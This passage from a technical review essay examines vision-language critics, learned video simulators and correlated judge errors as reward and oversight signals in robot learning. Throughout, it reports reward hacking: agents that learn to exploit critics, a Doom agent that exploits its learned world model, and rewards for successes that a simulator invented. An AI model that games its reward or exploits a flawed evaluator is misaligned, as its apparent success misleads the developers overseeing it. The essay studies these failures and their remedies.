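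Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on the ground truth. In the stacking placement where Robometer had done the most harm, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%. Those trials took place after the others, so a change in the set-up could explain part of the difference.

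Two controls help show why the repair works. Rendering the scene a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the second rendering does not explain the improvement. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre, cut successes to 25 out of 512. The rule failed because the agent had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes.

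Re-rendering only requires knowing which objects the instruction names, whereas a ground-truth reward needs a new definition of success for every task, such as a 54 mm threshold for a drawer. A developer who can read and edit object positions could write those rewards instead, but re-rendering saves a lot of work if the simulator contains hundreds of tasks.

Re-rendering requires rewinding the scene, which isn't possible with a real robot, although policies trained this way can be transferred to one. Re-rendering might also produce impossible pictures if the robot had to move one object to reach another. Because the critic never receives evidence that the upper drawer moved, it cannot penalise the robot for pulling that drawer out before it succeeds. The evidence so far covers two tasks and one critic.

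Luo and colleagues also tested an alternative, a small success detector trained on 384 drawer episodes labelled from the simulator's state. Training with it from the second starting policy raised success by 15.8 points and did not increase wrong-object failures. Multiplying its score by Robometer's brought no measurable benefit.

The detector was less separate from the agent than Robometer in two respects, because it used the agent's own cameras and image encoder. It was still the better critic because it had learned from measured outcomes on this task, but it would need new labels for the next one.

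### False positives and better prompts

A critic can also fail by signalling success too early. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used an off-the-shelf vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, as a success detector for a simulated robot that had to fit a nut onto a peg. The critic's score rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The critic often signalled success as soon as the robot picked up the nut.

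Their remedy leaves the model alone and rewrites its instruction. They start with three demonstrations and cut each one off at every time step, which gives many clips that stop too early and a few that show the finished task. A second vision-language model receives examples of the critic's mistakes and proposes a new wording. If the new wording does better on the clips, it replaces the old one, and the process repeats 100 times. The measure of "better" is

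$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01\times\text{share of finished clips accepted}$$

This scoring puts nearly all the weight on avoiding false positives, so a prompt that makes the critic reject everything gets 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Because the search can settle on such a prompt, the team ran it ten times and kept the best result.

For a task in which the robot moves a can, the new wording cut the critic's false positives from 26.1% to zero but made it miss 31.2% of the finished clips. This is still an improvement for training because the original false positives were not random. The original critic tended to report success when the can was in the gripper, and an agent can learn to end every episode there, whereas a missed success only withholds a reward that the robot had earned. If the errors had been random, the original critic would have given the clearer signal,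 with average scores of 1.00 for finished clips and .26 for unfinished ones, a gap of .74 compared with .69 after tuning.

On four simulated tasks, policies trained with the tuned prompts outperformed those trained with the original prompts by up to 40%, and on one task they did almost as well as policies trained on the ground truth. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, training with a tuned prompt worked about as well as training with a hand-written success test.

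The error rates come from the same clips that the search used, so they probably understate the tuned critic's errors on new clips. One prompt described a blue stick as red, which worked with the model's perception under that camera but might fail under different lighting. More importantly for the drawer problem, every unfinished clip came from a demonstration that went on to succeed. None showed the robot completing the task with the wrong object, so nothing in the search favoured wording that would detect that mistake.

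### Frozen success detectors and trained progress critics

*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* argues against fine-tuning critics, on the grounds that vision-language models learn to answer questions about images and so are better suited to judging whether a task is done than how much of it is done. Leaving the model frozen also lets developers use the strongest commercial models, which they can't retrain freely.

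The paper's method asks GPT-5.5 at most one yes-or-no question per episode. First, a video model adapted using three to five demonstrations generates a video of the task being done from the current starting position. If no frame of the real episode resembles the end of that video, the episode counts as a failure and the method does not query GPT-5.5. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 receives the most similar frame, the first frame of the episode, and the last frame of the generated video. The agent also earns a small reward at every step for following the generated video.

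In a test on closing a tap, the model was right 100% of the time with the reference images and 42% of the time without them. It recognised every success when the robot arm was close to its position in the demonstrations, but only 20% of successes when the arm was somewhere else. A robot that learned to close the tap with its arm in a different position would therefore often go unrewarded.

Agents trained from scratch with this method did better on 12 simulated tasks than agents trained with RoboReward, Robometer and other fine-tuned critics. This supports the method as a whole more than the argument for frozen models, because GPT-5.5 is far stronger than the critics it was compared with, most of which also had no demonstrations of the task. The method's step-by-step reward, itself a kind of progress score, guided the agents towards the goal, and they learned much more slowly without it. Without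 GPT-5.5 to check that the goal had been reached, an agent could earn a high reward by copying the arm's movements and never moving the object.

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct comparison by testing the same model before and after fine-tuning. They made three critics from Qwen3-VL 8B. One detects whether the task is complete, one picks which of two frames is closer to the goal, and one estimates how far the task has progressed. Each critic then supplied the reward for improving a robot policy in simulation. The policy started with a success rate of 55.6%, and training on the simulator's own reward raised it to 60.7%.

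| Form of score | Success after training with the original model | Success after training with the fine-tuned critic |
|---|---|---|
| Task complete or not | 57.6% | 57.0% |
| Better of two frames | 53.3% | 56.6% |
| Progress | 54.4% | 58.9% |

Fine-tuning raised the success detector's accuracy on a test set only from 69.2% to 69.4%, too little to be useful. It made more difference to progress scores. Training on the original model's scores left the policy slightly worse than before, while training on the fine-tuned model's scores produced the best result of any critic. Keeping the model frozen therefore seems reasonable for success detection, but these results are no reason to give up on progress scores.

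The sum of the three fine-tuned scores gave 55.3%, lower than any of them alone. RoboReward 8B gave 53.4%, below the starting policy, though the experiment queried it every ten steps and not just at the end of each episode. All these differences are small, and even the best critic's lead over the starting policy is less than two standard errors. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per reward, so a second run might change the order.

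Their real-robot results are larger. The team collected 60 episodes for each of four tasks, scored them for progress, and trained the policy to imitate the high-scoring ones. Because this is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, the agent has less opportunity to exploit the critic. Success rose on all four tasks with the fine-tuned critic, for example from 46.7% to 61.7% on opening a drawer. When the original model selected the episodes, success on the drawer fell to 18.3%, although it did slightly better than the fine-tuned critic at selecting episodes of pulling a tissue from a box.

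Wu and colleagues also compared the progress critic with the simulator's state and found an AUROC of .874 on episodes from the starting policy and .950 after training. Both are higher than Robometer's .850 in the drawer task. But these are also overall figures, and we can't rule out the same problem without a count of wrong-object failures.

### Driving without a learned critic

Some tasks need no learned critic, because a program can compute everything the developer wants to reward. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, is a recent example. The team turned recorded traffic scenes into a simulator in which other cars can react, and trained a driving policy there from scratch. That policy receives exact positions instead of camera images. A second, camera-based agent then learned to copy its driving. The paper uses "critic" to mean a value function.

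The reward at each step is

$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Big(g_t+\frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\Big)$$

The penalty $h_t$ is 1 for a collision and about 2 or more, depending on speed, for leaving the road. Either event ends the episode and sets $d_t$ to 1, which cancels the rest of the formula. The bonus $g_t$ is 0.5 when the car first reaches its goal. The six quality scores $q_{t,k}$, each between 0 and 1, cover crossing lanes, staying centred, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to a possible collision and speeding. The formula multiplies these scores, so a zero on any one makes the product zero for that step. An episode lasts up to 110 steps, so perfect driving earns a total of 1 for quality.

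Speed is one large advantage. Training covered about 470 million simulated episodes in 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. The progress critic from Wu and colleagues takes about 0.36 seconds per query. At that rate, 96 processors each handling one query at a time would take nearly three weeks to score every episode once.

The results are strong when judged by similar rules. On a benchmark of recorded scenes, the best camera-based agent scored 95.3 and the human drivers scored 94.8. But the humans had a perfect score for avoiding collisions, where the agent scored 99.2. They lost points almost entirely on progress, scoring 87.5 to the agent's 92.5. Few passengers would consider the agent's driving better, and the earlier finding that such rules penalise careful human drivers applies here too.

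Rules can also leave something out, as in *DriveZero*, whose reward doesn't cover traffic lights. In a separate experiment, adding a penalty for running red lights reduced violations from 3.88% to 2.03%. Because the main driving benchmark doesn't count red-light violations either, all six of its scores fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points, and a developer who chose the policy with the best score would have picked the one that ran more red lights.

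As in the drawer task, success on the chosen measure hides a fault that the measure does not cover. This fault is easier to find, because anyone who reads the formula can notice that traffic lights are missing. In the drawer task, it took thousands of labelled episodes to establish that the word "middle" has little effect on Robometer's scores.

Xiaomi has since run a version of the policy on a small fleet of real cars, where neural networks must estimate the positions that the simulator supplied exactly. The team describes a drive on a crowded city road but gives no figures for it. The rules also need stored positions, which a simulator that generates only images lacks.

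## Experiments with learned simulators

Luo and colleagues checked the critic against stored positions in the drawer task, but this is impossible in a learned simulator that generates only images. There, the critic judges images that another neural network has produced, and either network can be wrong.

To keep the two errors apart, let $R$ be the agent's success rate in reality, $S$ the share of generated episodes that show a success, and $C$ the share that the critic scores as successes. Then

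$$C-R=(C-S)+(S-R)$$

The first bracket is the critic's error and the second is the simulator's. A perfect critic makes the first zero but leaves the second unchanged. Training doesn't distinguish between the two errors. They can also cancel, for example if the simulator shows too few successes and the critic is too generous, so a match between $C$ and $R$ does not prove that either network is accurate.

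### How an accurate critic rewards a failure

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, give an example in which the simulator generates a successful grasp and the real robot, making the same movements, fails. Their agent is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. One of its tasks is to put a banana on a plate. With some invented details, a false success could arise like this:

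1. The agent closes the gripper a few millimetres to one side of the banana. A real gripper would close on nothing.
2. The simulator takes in the recent frames and the commanded movements and predicts the next few frames. In these, the banana rises with the gripper, as it did in many of the videos that the simulator learned from.
3. The generated frames become the input for the next prediction. Since they show the banana in the gripper, the simulator continues by moving it to the plate along with the arm.
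4. The critic, a small image classifier, receives a picture of a banana on a plate and reports success.
5. The training algorithm compares several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The badly aimed grasp becomes more likely.

The critic judges the picture in step 4 correctly, and a person would give the same answer. The error occurs in step 2, but it reaches the agent as a reward from the critic. A better critic would not help, but sending the same movements to a real arm would expose the problem at once.

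Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why such errors grow. The simulator builds on its own output, so a small early mistake affects everything after it. Also, as training changes the agent, its movements become less like those in the recordings the simulator learned from.

### The agent that put out fireballs

The problem is older than video models. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to survive in a room from the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs. The reward was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, so there was no critic for the agent to exploit. The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and trained another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player died. The agent then practised entirely inside these predictions.

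In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the real game has no such trick. The agent also received the simulator's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber say helped it find exploits.

Their remedy was to make the predictions more random, using a setting called temperature.

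| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned game never fired, so the agent could get a nearly perfect score without learning to dodge. Higher temperatures made exploits less reliable. In the real game, where random play scored 210, the best agent lasted well over the 750 steps that count as solving the task. But the agent with the highest score in the learned game was the worst of the five in the real one. Finding the right temperature therefore required tests in the real game, which are easy to run for Doom but expensive for a robot.

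### WoVR's controls on invented outcomes

WoVR, from February 2026, is designed to limit the damage from the errors a learned simulator will sometimes make. Its simulator is an open video model, Wan2.2, adapted to respond to robot actions. The simulator always receives the first frame of the episode along with the most recent ones, to keep the scene from drifting. Jiang and colleagues also add noise to the recent frames during training, so that the simulator learns to cope with imperfect input like its own output. When they left out the first frame, a standard measure of visual difference from the true video over 512 frames rose from 0.091 to 0.133.

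They also started some practice episodes from recorded frames just before the point where the agent usually fails. The simulator then has to predict only the decisive part of the task, instead of a long approach during which errors build up.

Finally, they realign the simulator with the agent. After a first phase of training, the improved agent performs more episodes in the real environment, and they retrain the simulator on the new recordings. Before this step, success in the simulator could keep rising while real success lagged behind, widening the gap $S-R$. The gap narrowed afterwards.

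The main test used LIBERO, a benchmark of manipulation tasks. Its physics simulator stands in for reality and supplies the true outcomes. The agent began with one demonstration per task. Each method could then use 2,500 LIBERO episodes for each group of ten tasks.

| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 36.4% | 48.2% | 13.8% | 40.5% |
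| Training directly in LIBERO | 66.6% | 45.2% | 52.2% | 14.6% | 44.6% |
| WMPO | 67.8% | 65.4% | 56.6% | 13.8% | 50.9% |
| WoVR | 84.2% | 80.8% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 69.5% |

WMPO, an earlier method, also trains in a learned simulator but lacks WoVR's controls. It did not improve performance on the long tasks, where prediction errors have the most time to accumulate. Direct training did badly because 2,500 episodes are very few for this kind of algorithm. A learned simulator can generate far more practice from the same recordings.

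On the Spatial and Object tasks together, WoVR raised success from 50.0% to 82.5%. No single control explains this result. Success was 79.7% without the late starting points, and 77.5% without realignment but with the same number of recordings. Even 77.5% is well above WMPO's 66.6%, so the simulator's design probably matters most.

On a Franka robot arm, WoVR raised average success over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%, while WMPO reached 64.5%. On the less precise AgileX Piper arm, WoVR raised it from 15.5% to 28.9%, while WMPO reached 18.9%. Each figure comes from 90 trials, so WoVR's lead over WMPO on the Piper could be chance. But these results were measured on physical robots, and the LIBERO figures also come from outside the learned simulator, unlike SIMA 2's scores in Genie 3.

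Jiang and colleagues also replaced the small image classifier with a vision-language model that gives progress scores. The agent learned faster at first but reached a similar final success rate, and generating practice episodes took about three times as long.

### HaWMPO's reliability score

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, published in September, start from WoVR's simulator and add a model that estimates how unreliable each generated clip is. This model receives eight generated frames, the movements that led to them, the current image and the first image of the episode. It returns a score $H$ between 0 and 1, which reduces the critic's reward $r$:

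$$\hat r=(1-\alpha H)\,r$$

The model receives the movements, so it could in principle flag the banana in step 2, which the critic cannot do from a picture of the plate.

HaWMPO raised average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks from 48.7% to 63.7%. WoVR reached 60.9% in the same experiment, but Chen and colleagues reran it without realignment, so the comparison doesn't show that HaWMPO beats the full WoVR method. On the Goal tasks, HaWMPO did slightly worse than this version of WoVR, with 61.6% against 64.0%, but increasing $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1 raised HaWMPO's result to 66.2%. On a G1 humanoid robot, success rose from 67.5% (27 of 40 trials) to 80.0% (32 of 40), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

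The formula may explain why the gains are modest. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, even a clip with the worst possible score keeps 70% of its reward. The training algorithm then rescales the rewards within each group of attempts by their spread. If a group contains three failures and one invented success, rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.7 have the same effect after rescaling as 0, 0, 0 and 1. The penalty therefore matters only if the group also contains a success that the model scores as more reliable.

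Chen and colleagues tested the reliability model on 50 clips, 18 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. It had an AUROC of 0.94. A standard measure of image quality had an AUROC of 0.31, which is worse than guessing. In this small sample, then, clips that scored higher on image quality were more often labelled as hallucinated. Even so, image quality makes up a quarter of the score that the reliability model learned to predict.

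### WoVR+ and long tasks

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) extends the method to robots with several cameras and to longer tasks. Its simulator has to generate a head view and two wrist views that are consistent with each other.

The team also changed the random noise that reinforcement learning adds to the agent's movements so that it tries new things. Separate noise at every instant makes the arm jitter, and the simulator predicts jittery motion poorly. Applying the same noise throughout each short sequence of movements gave final success rates of 92% and 94% on two simulated tasks, compared with 74% and 86% for separate noise.

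On those two tasks, training in the learned simulator worked much better than direct training with the same amount of real data. Direct training without a limit on data did better still, reaching 95% and 99%. The learned simulator helps by reducing the number of real episodes needed, so a developer who already has a fast and accurate physics simulator has less reason to use a learned one.

On six tasks with real robots, average success rose from 39.2% to 55.8% over 120 trials. The simulator had learned from 120 real episodes per task, and reinforcement learning required no additional real episodes.

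The longest task was packing a phone, which takes about 70 seconds. The robot positions the base of the box, puts the phone in, turns the lid over and closes it. When the simulator generated the whole task from the start, objects drifted or disappeared, and the simulator increasingly overestimated how often the robot completed the later stages. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the agent practise each stage separately, starting from recorded images, with a different critic for each stage.

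| Training | Success in 20 real trials |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% |
| Whole task, reward at the end | 50% |
| Whole task, reward for each stage | 55% |
| Last stage only, a simplified version of WoVR's late starts | 50% |
| Separate stages, practised as often as whole attempts reach them | 20% |
| Separate stages, practised equally often | 75% |

The last two rows use the same simulator, critics and starting images, and differ only in the proportions of practice. One policy closed the lid in 4 of the 18 trials that reached that step, and the other in 15 of 16. Shorter predictions were therefore not sufficient, because the agent also needed enough practice at the end of the task. The exact figures are uncertain because there is one result per method and only 20 trials.

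### Choosing an action from predicted images

A learned simulator and a critic can also help an agent without training it. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, June 2026) uses them to choose between possible movements. The agent proposes 100 short sequences of movement, and the method keeps the five that differ most. A video model predicts the image at the end of each sequence, and a critic compares the five images in pairs. The robot carries out the start of the sequence whose image wins the most comparisons, then takes a new camera image and repeats the process. *Cosmos Policy* chooses in a similar way, but it uses versions of one network instead of three separate models.

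The critic learned from pairs of images, one showing an agent's success and the other the same agent's failure from the same starting position. On simulated tasks, it picked the better image 94% of the time, compared with 55% for Gemini 3. Learning from failures as well as successes helped. A robot picked up a Lego brick in 16 of 50 trials with the full critic, 12 with a critic that had learned only from successes, and 11 without a critic.

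Across three physical tasks, the number of successes in 150 trials rose from 40 to 56, an average increase of 11 percentage points. On a fourth task, pushing a bowl onto a mat, the overlap between bowl and mat more than doubled. In simulation, success over 18 tasks rose from 43.6% to 49.5%.

The simulated test helps separate the two sources of error because a conventional simulator, rather than a video model, rendered the five images. The success rate still fell on five of the 18 tasks, including moving an object from a sink to a counter, where it dropped from 88.8% to 75.7%. Those losses must come from the critic or from judging a movement by its immediate result.

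On the physical robot, the video model added errors, sometimes showing the gripper holding the Lego brick when the real grasp failed. Choosing the best of five images makes this worse, because an image with a false grasp will be chosen over four accurate images of near misses. But these errors do less harm than in training, because the next decision starts from a real camera image and the agent's weights stay the same.

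Speed is another obstacle. Predicting and comparing the images takes about 26 seconds on eight high-end graphics processors, and the robot then moves for about 1.6 seconds.

### Checking a simulator against reality

A convincing video can show the wrong outcome, so it is more useful to test whether agents succeed as often in the simulator as they do in reality. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) makes this comparison using Google DeepMind's video model Veo. The team ran eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks, both in the simulator and on real two-armed robots, with more than 1,600 real trials. People judged the generated videos, so the result was not affected by a critic model's errors.

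The simulator ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. The team then added toys, covered the table with a coloured cloth or asked for an unfamiliar object. For the best policy, the predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86. The videos also showed the robot reaching for the wrong object, such as a banana when it had to put a pink brush in a bowl.

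The team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated video, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it, and the real robot did the same in a test with props. The simulator can be less accurate for this purpose, because a false alarm leads to only one extra real test, but a danger it fails to show could still go unnoticed. The episodes lasted only eight seconds, and in one of them an object appeared from nowhere.

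Zhou and colleagues report an even closer match for WoVR+, with a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real success. That figure covers two policies on each of three tasks, so part of the correlation comes from some tasks being harder than others in both simulation and reality.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, that a simulator may be useful for ranking policies and still be unsafe for improving them if an agent can exploit it. The good match between Veo's results and real ones doesn't rule this out, because the policies tested had learned from human demonstrations and nothing had pushed them towards the simulator's mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber's scores show how badly a simulator's ranking can fail once agents have trained in it. Developers who train in a simulator therefore need to repeat the comparison of simulated and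 real results with the trained agent.

### Realism claims from driving companies

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, says that its simulator has a realism score of 99.7%, a figure its founder, Raquel Urtasun, announced in *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025). Waabi copies one moment from a recording of a real drive into the simulator, lets the virtual truck drive on from there, and measures how far the result differs from what really happened, according to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*. BetaKit's *Waabi develops realism metric to gauge reliability of autonomous vehicle simulators* notes that the metric is Waabi's own.

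Pairing each simulated drive with a real one is sound because the simulator is checked against a recording it cannot change. But the score covers only situations that have already occurred on a real truck's drive. If most of these are uneventful motorway driving, the average score could stay close to 100% even if the simulator handled sudden braking badly.

Waymo built the Waymo World Model on Genie 3 and promotes it mainly for simulating rare situations, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant on the road. Most such scenes have no recording to compare the simulation with. Engineers can control the model by changing the car's driving, the layout of the scene or a written description. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation, which Waymo calls its most realistic option because the scene is real. But the footage cannot show how other drivers would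 have reacted if the car had behaved differently.

Waymo's own description contains no measurements of accuracy. The company told Axios that internal benchmarks show "the highest level of realism to date", but gave no figure (*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*).

| Simulator | What the developer compared | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo, for robots | Success in generated videos and in real trials | Accurate ranking of eight policies, rates too low | Google DeepMind, which also made the policies |
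| WoVR+, for robots | Simulated and real success on three tasks | Correlation of 0.97 | The researchers who built it |
| Waabi World | Simulated and recorded drives | 99.7% | Waabi |
| Waymo World Model | Not published | "Highest level of realism to date" | Waymo |

All four results come from the developers themselves, but the two robotics teams published enough detail for others to examine how they made the comparison.

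Two safety researchers told Axios they were worried about this reliance on simulation. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said that only testing can show whether a simulator is good enough and that companies do too little of it. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asked where the ground truth is when one AI system learns from another. Urtasun said that companies should have to prove their simulators are realistic before regulators accept simulated driving tests. Such a rule would favour Waabi, because according to Axios other companies do not share comparable measurements.

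## Measurements of errors that models share

Koopman's worry about one AI system learning from another matters most when the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of episodes and its critic misses 5% of those failures. Then 0.5% of all episodes are undetected failures. If the critic shares the agent's blind spots, it might miss 60% of the failures, which would raise the figure to 6%.

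A critic's overall accuracy doesn't reveal which case applies. Let $p_a$ be the share of episodes in which the agent fails, $p_c$ the share that the critic scores wrongly, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two. The share of undetected failures is then

$$U=p_a\,p_c+\rho\sqrt{p_a(1-p_a)\,p_c(1-p_c)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this identity for two language models that judge the same claims, but it holds for any two yes-or-no events. If a critic is wrong about 6% of episodes and its errors are unrelated to the agent's, $\rho$ is 0 and 0.6% of episodes are undetected failures. If all the critic's errors fall on episodes in which the agent fails, $\rho$ is about 0.76 and 6% are undetected failures. The critic is 94% accurate in both cases. Even a correlation of 0.25 gives 2.4%, four times the figure for unrelated errors.

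Training then changes the mix of episodes. Suppose the critic scores every failure it detects 0 and everything else 1, so that a missed failure earns as much as a success. The reweighting rule gives these results for the two critics in the opening example:

| Strength of training (1/β) | Critic misses 5%: reported failures | True failures | Critic misses 60%: reported failures | True failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
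| 0 (no training) | 9.5% | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.03% | 6.3% |

By the end of training, both critics detect almost no failures. With the first critic, almost none remain, but with the second, about one episode in sixteen still fails. Training removes only the failures that the critic detects, so the detected failure rate approaches zero whatever the true rate is. The table also understates the problem, because it leaves out cases where a missed failure scores higher than a success. Robometer scored wrong stacks higher than correct ones in the cube-stacking task, and the wrong stacks more than tripled.

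### Separate programmers, shared failures

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. To make critical software reliable, some had people write several versions of a program separately, then ran them together and used the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two separate programs to control parts of its wings and compared their outputs continuously. Some engineers also proposed testing software this way, by assuming that an output was correct whenever two versions agreed. Both uses depend on the versions failing independently.

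*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

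Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, and on some inputs eight of them failed.

Proponents of the method objected that the students had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no sign that the study their critics cited had tested independence. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs had also rejected independence.

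According to the reply, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while a majority of three failed on only 0.004%. Voting helped a great deal, but the usual calculation, which assumes independent failures, would have predicted that the majority would fail on about 0.00015% of inputs, understating the risk more than twentyfold.

These joint failures often came from different faults. Some were in unrelated parts of the programs, but the same difficult inputs happened to trigger them. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. Developing critics separately likewise doesn't make hard cases easier. If the robot's arm hides the drawer, every critic that receives that camera view has the same problem, whoever built it.

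### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Language models have more in common than those 27 programs, since they learn from overlapping data with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

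Models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. On the first leaderboard, being from the same company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 5. Two accurate models from different companies can therefore share more errors than two weak models from the same company.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, using each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

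Could the agreement simply reflect how good the models are? Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Errors in the answer key might explain some of it, because two accurate models would both lose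 the mark on a question with a wrong key.

Similarity also affected scores when the judges marked free-text answers. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right against 41%. For all nine judges tested, models that made similar mistakes to the judge got higher scores, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

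They also found that a larger model trained on a smaller model's labels improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training. This link weakened after a correction for the difference in accuracy, but it did not disappear.

Most of these models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language-model judges such as Gemini 3.8 Flash with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. All the judges applied the same written criteria to essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts matched Jev's, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a second judge therefore raised accuracy by at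 most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

Some of these errors may instead be differences in convention. Jev and the language models gave lower marks than people did on most of the graded scales, which could happen if the human raters followed unwritten rules about what deserves a 3 or a 4. A developer who trains on the scores has the same problem either way, because the models agree with each other rather than with the people.

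### How many judges a panel is worth

If one critic is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to use several and take a vote. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors. Suppose $k$ judges make errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big[1+(k-1)r\big]$$

With $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would do as well:

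$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured $r$ for nine language models from seven model families. The models received 1,000 pairs of sentences and had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

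$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=\frac{9}{4.128}\approx 2.18$$

independent judges. Five judges would already be worth 1.95. However many more a developer added at the same correlation, the number could not exceed $1/r$, or about 2.6.

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if each of the nine models had kept its error rate but their errors had been independent. The table includes three other tasks: the same kind of question with different sentences, choosing the more plausible explanation, and choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

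| Task | Effective judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Plausible explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A panel of nine judges did no better than the best single judge, except on the first task, where it was 0.2 points better. But a developer needs correct labels to identify the best judge, and the panel is supposed to replace those labels.

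On the first task, all nine models agreed on 319 pairs but were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Choosing judges from different families helped little, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the models' errors are defensible readings that most people did not choose. Ambiguity is only part of the explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. By a rough estimate, ten people would be worth between four and six judges.

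### What averaging leaves behind

A critic that supplies a reward usually gives a graded score instead of a vote, and developers can average the scores of several critics. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show which errors this removes. Write the error of critic $j$ as $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all the critics and $u_j$ belongs to that critic alone. If these parts are independent, then for $J$ critics

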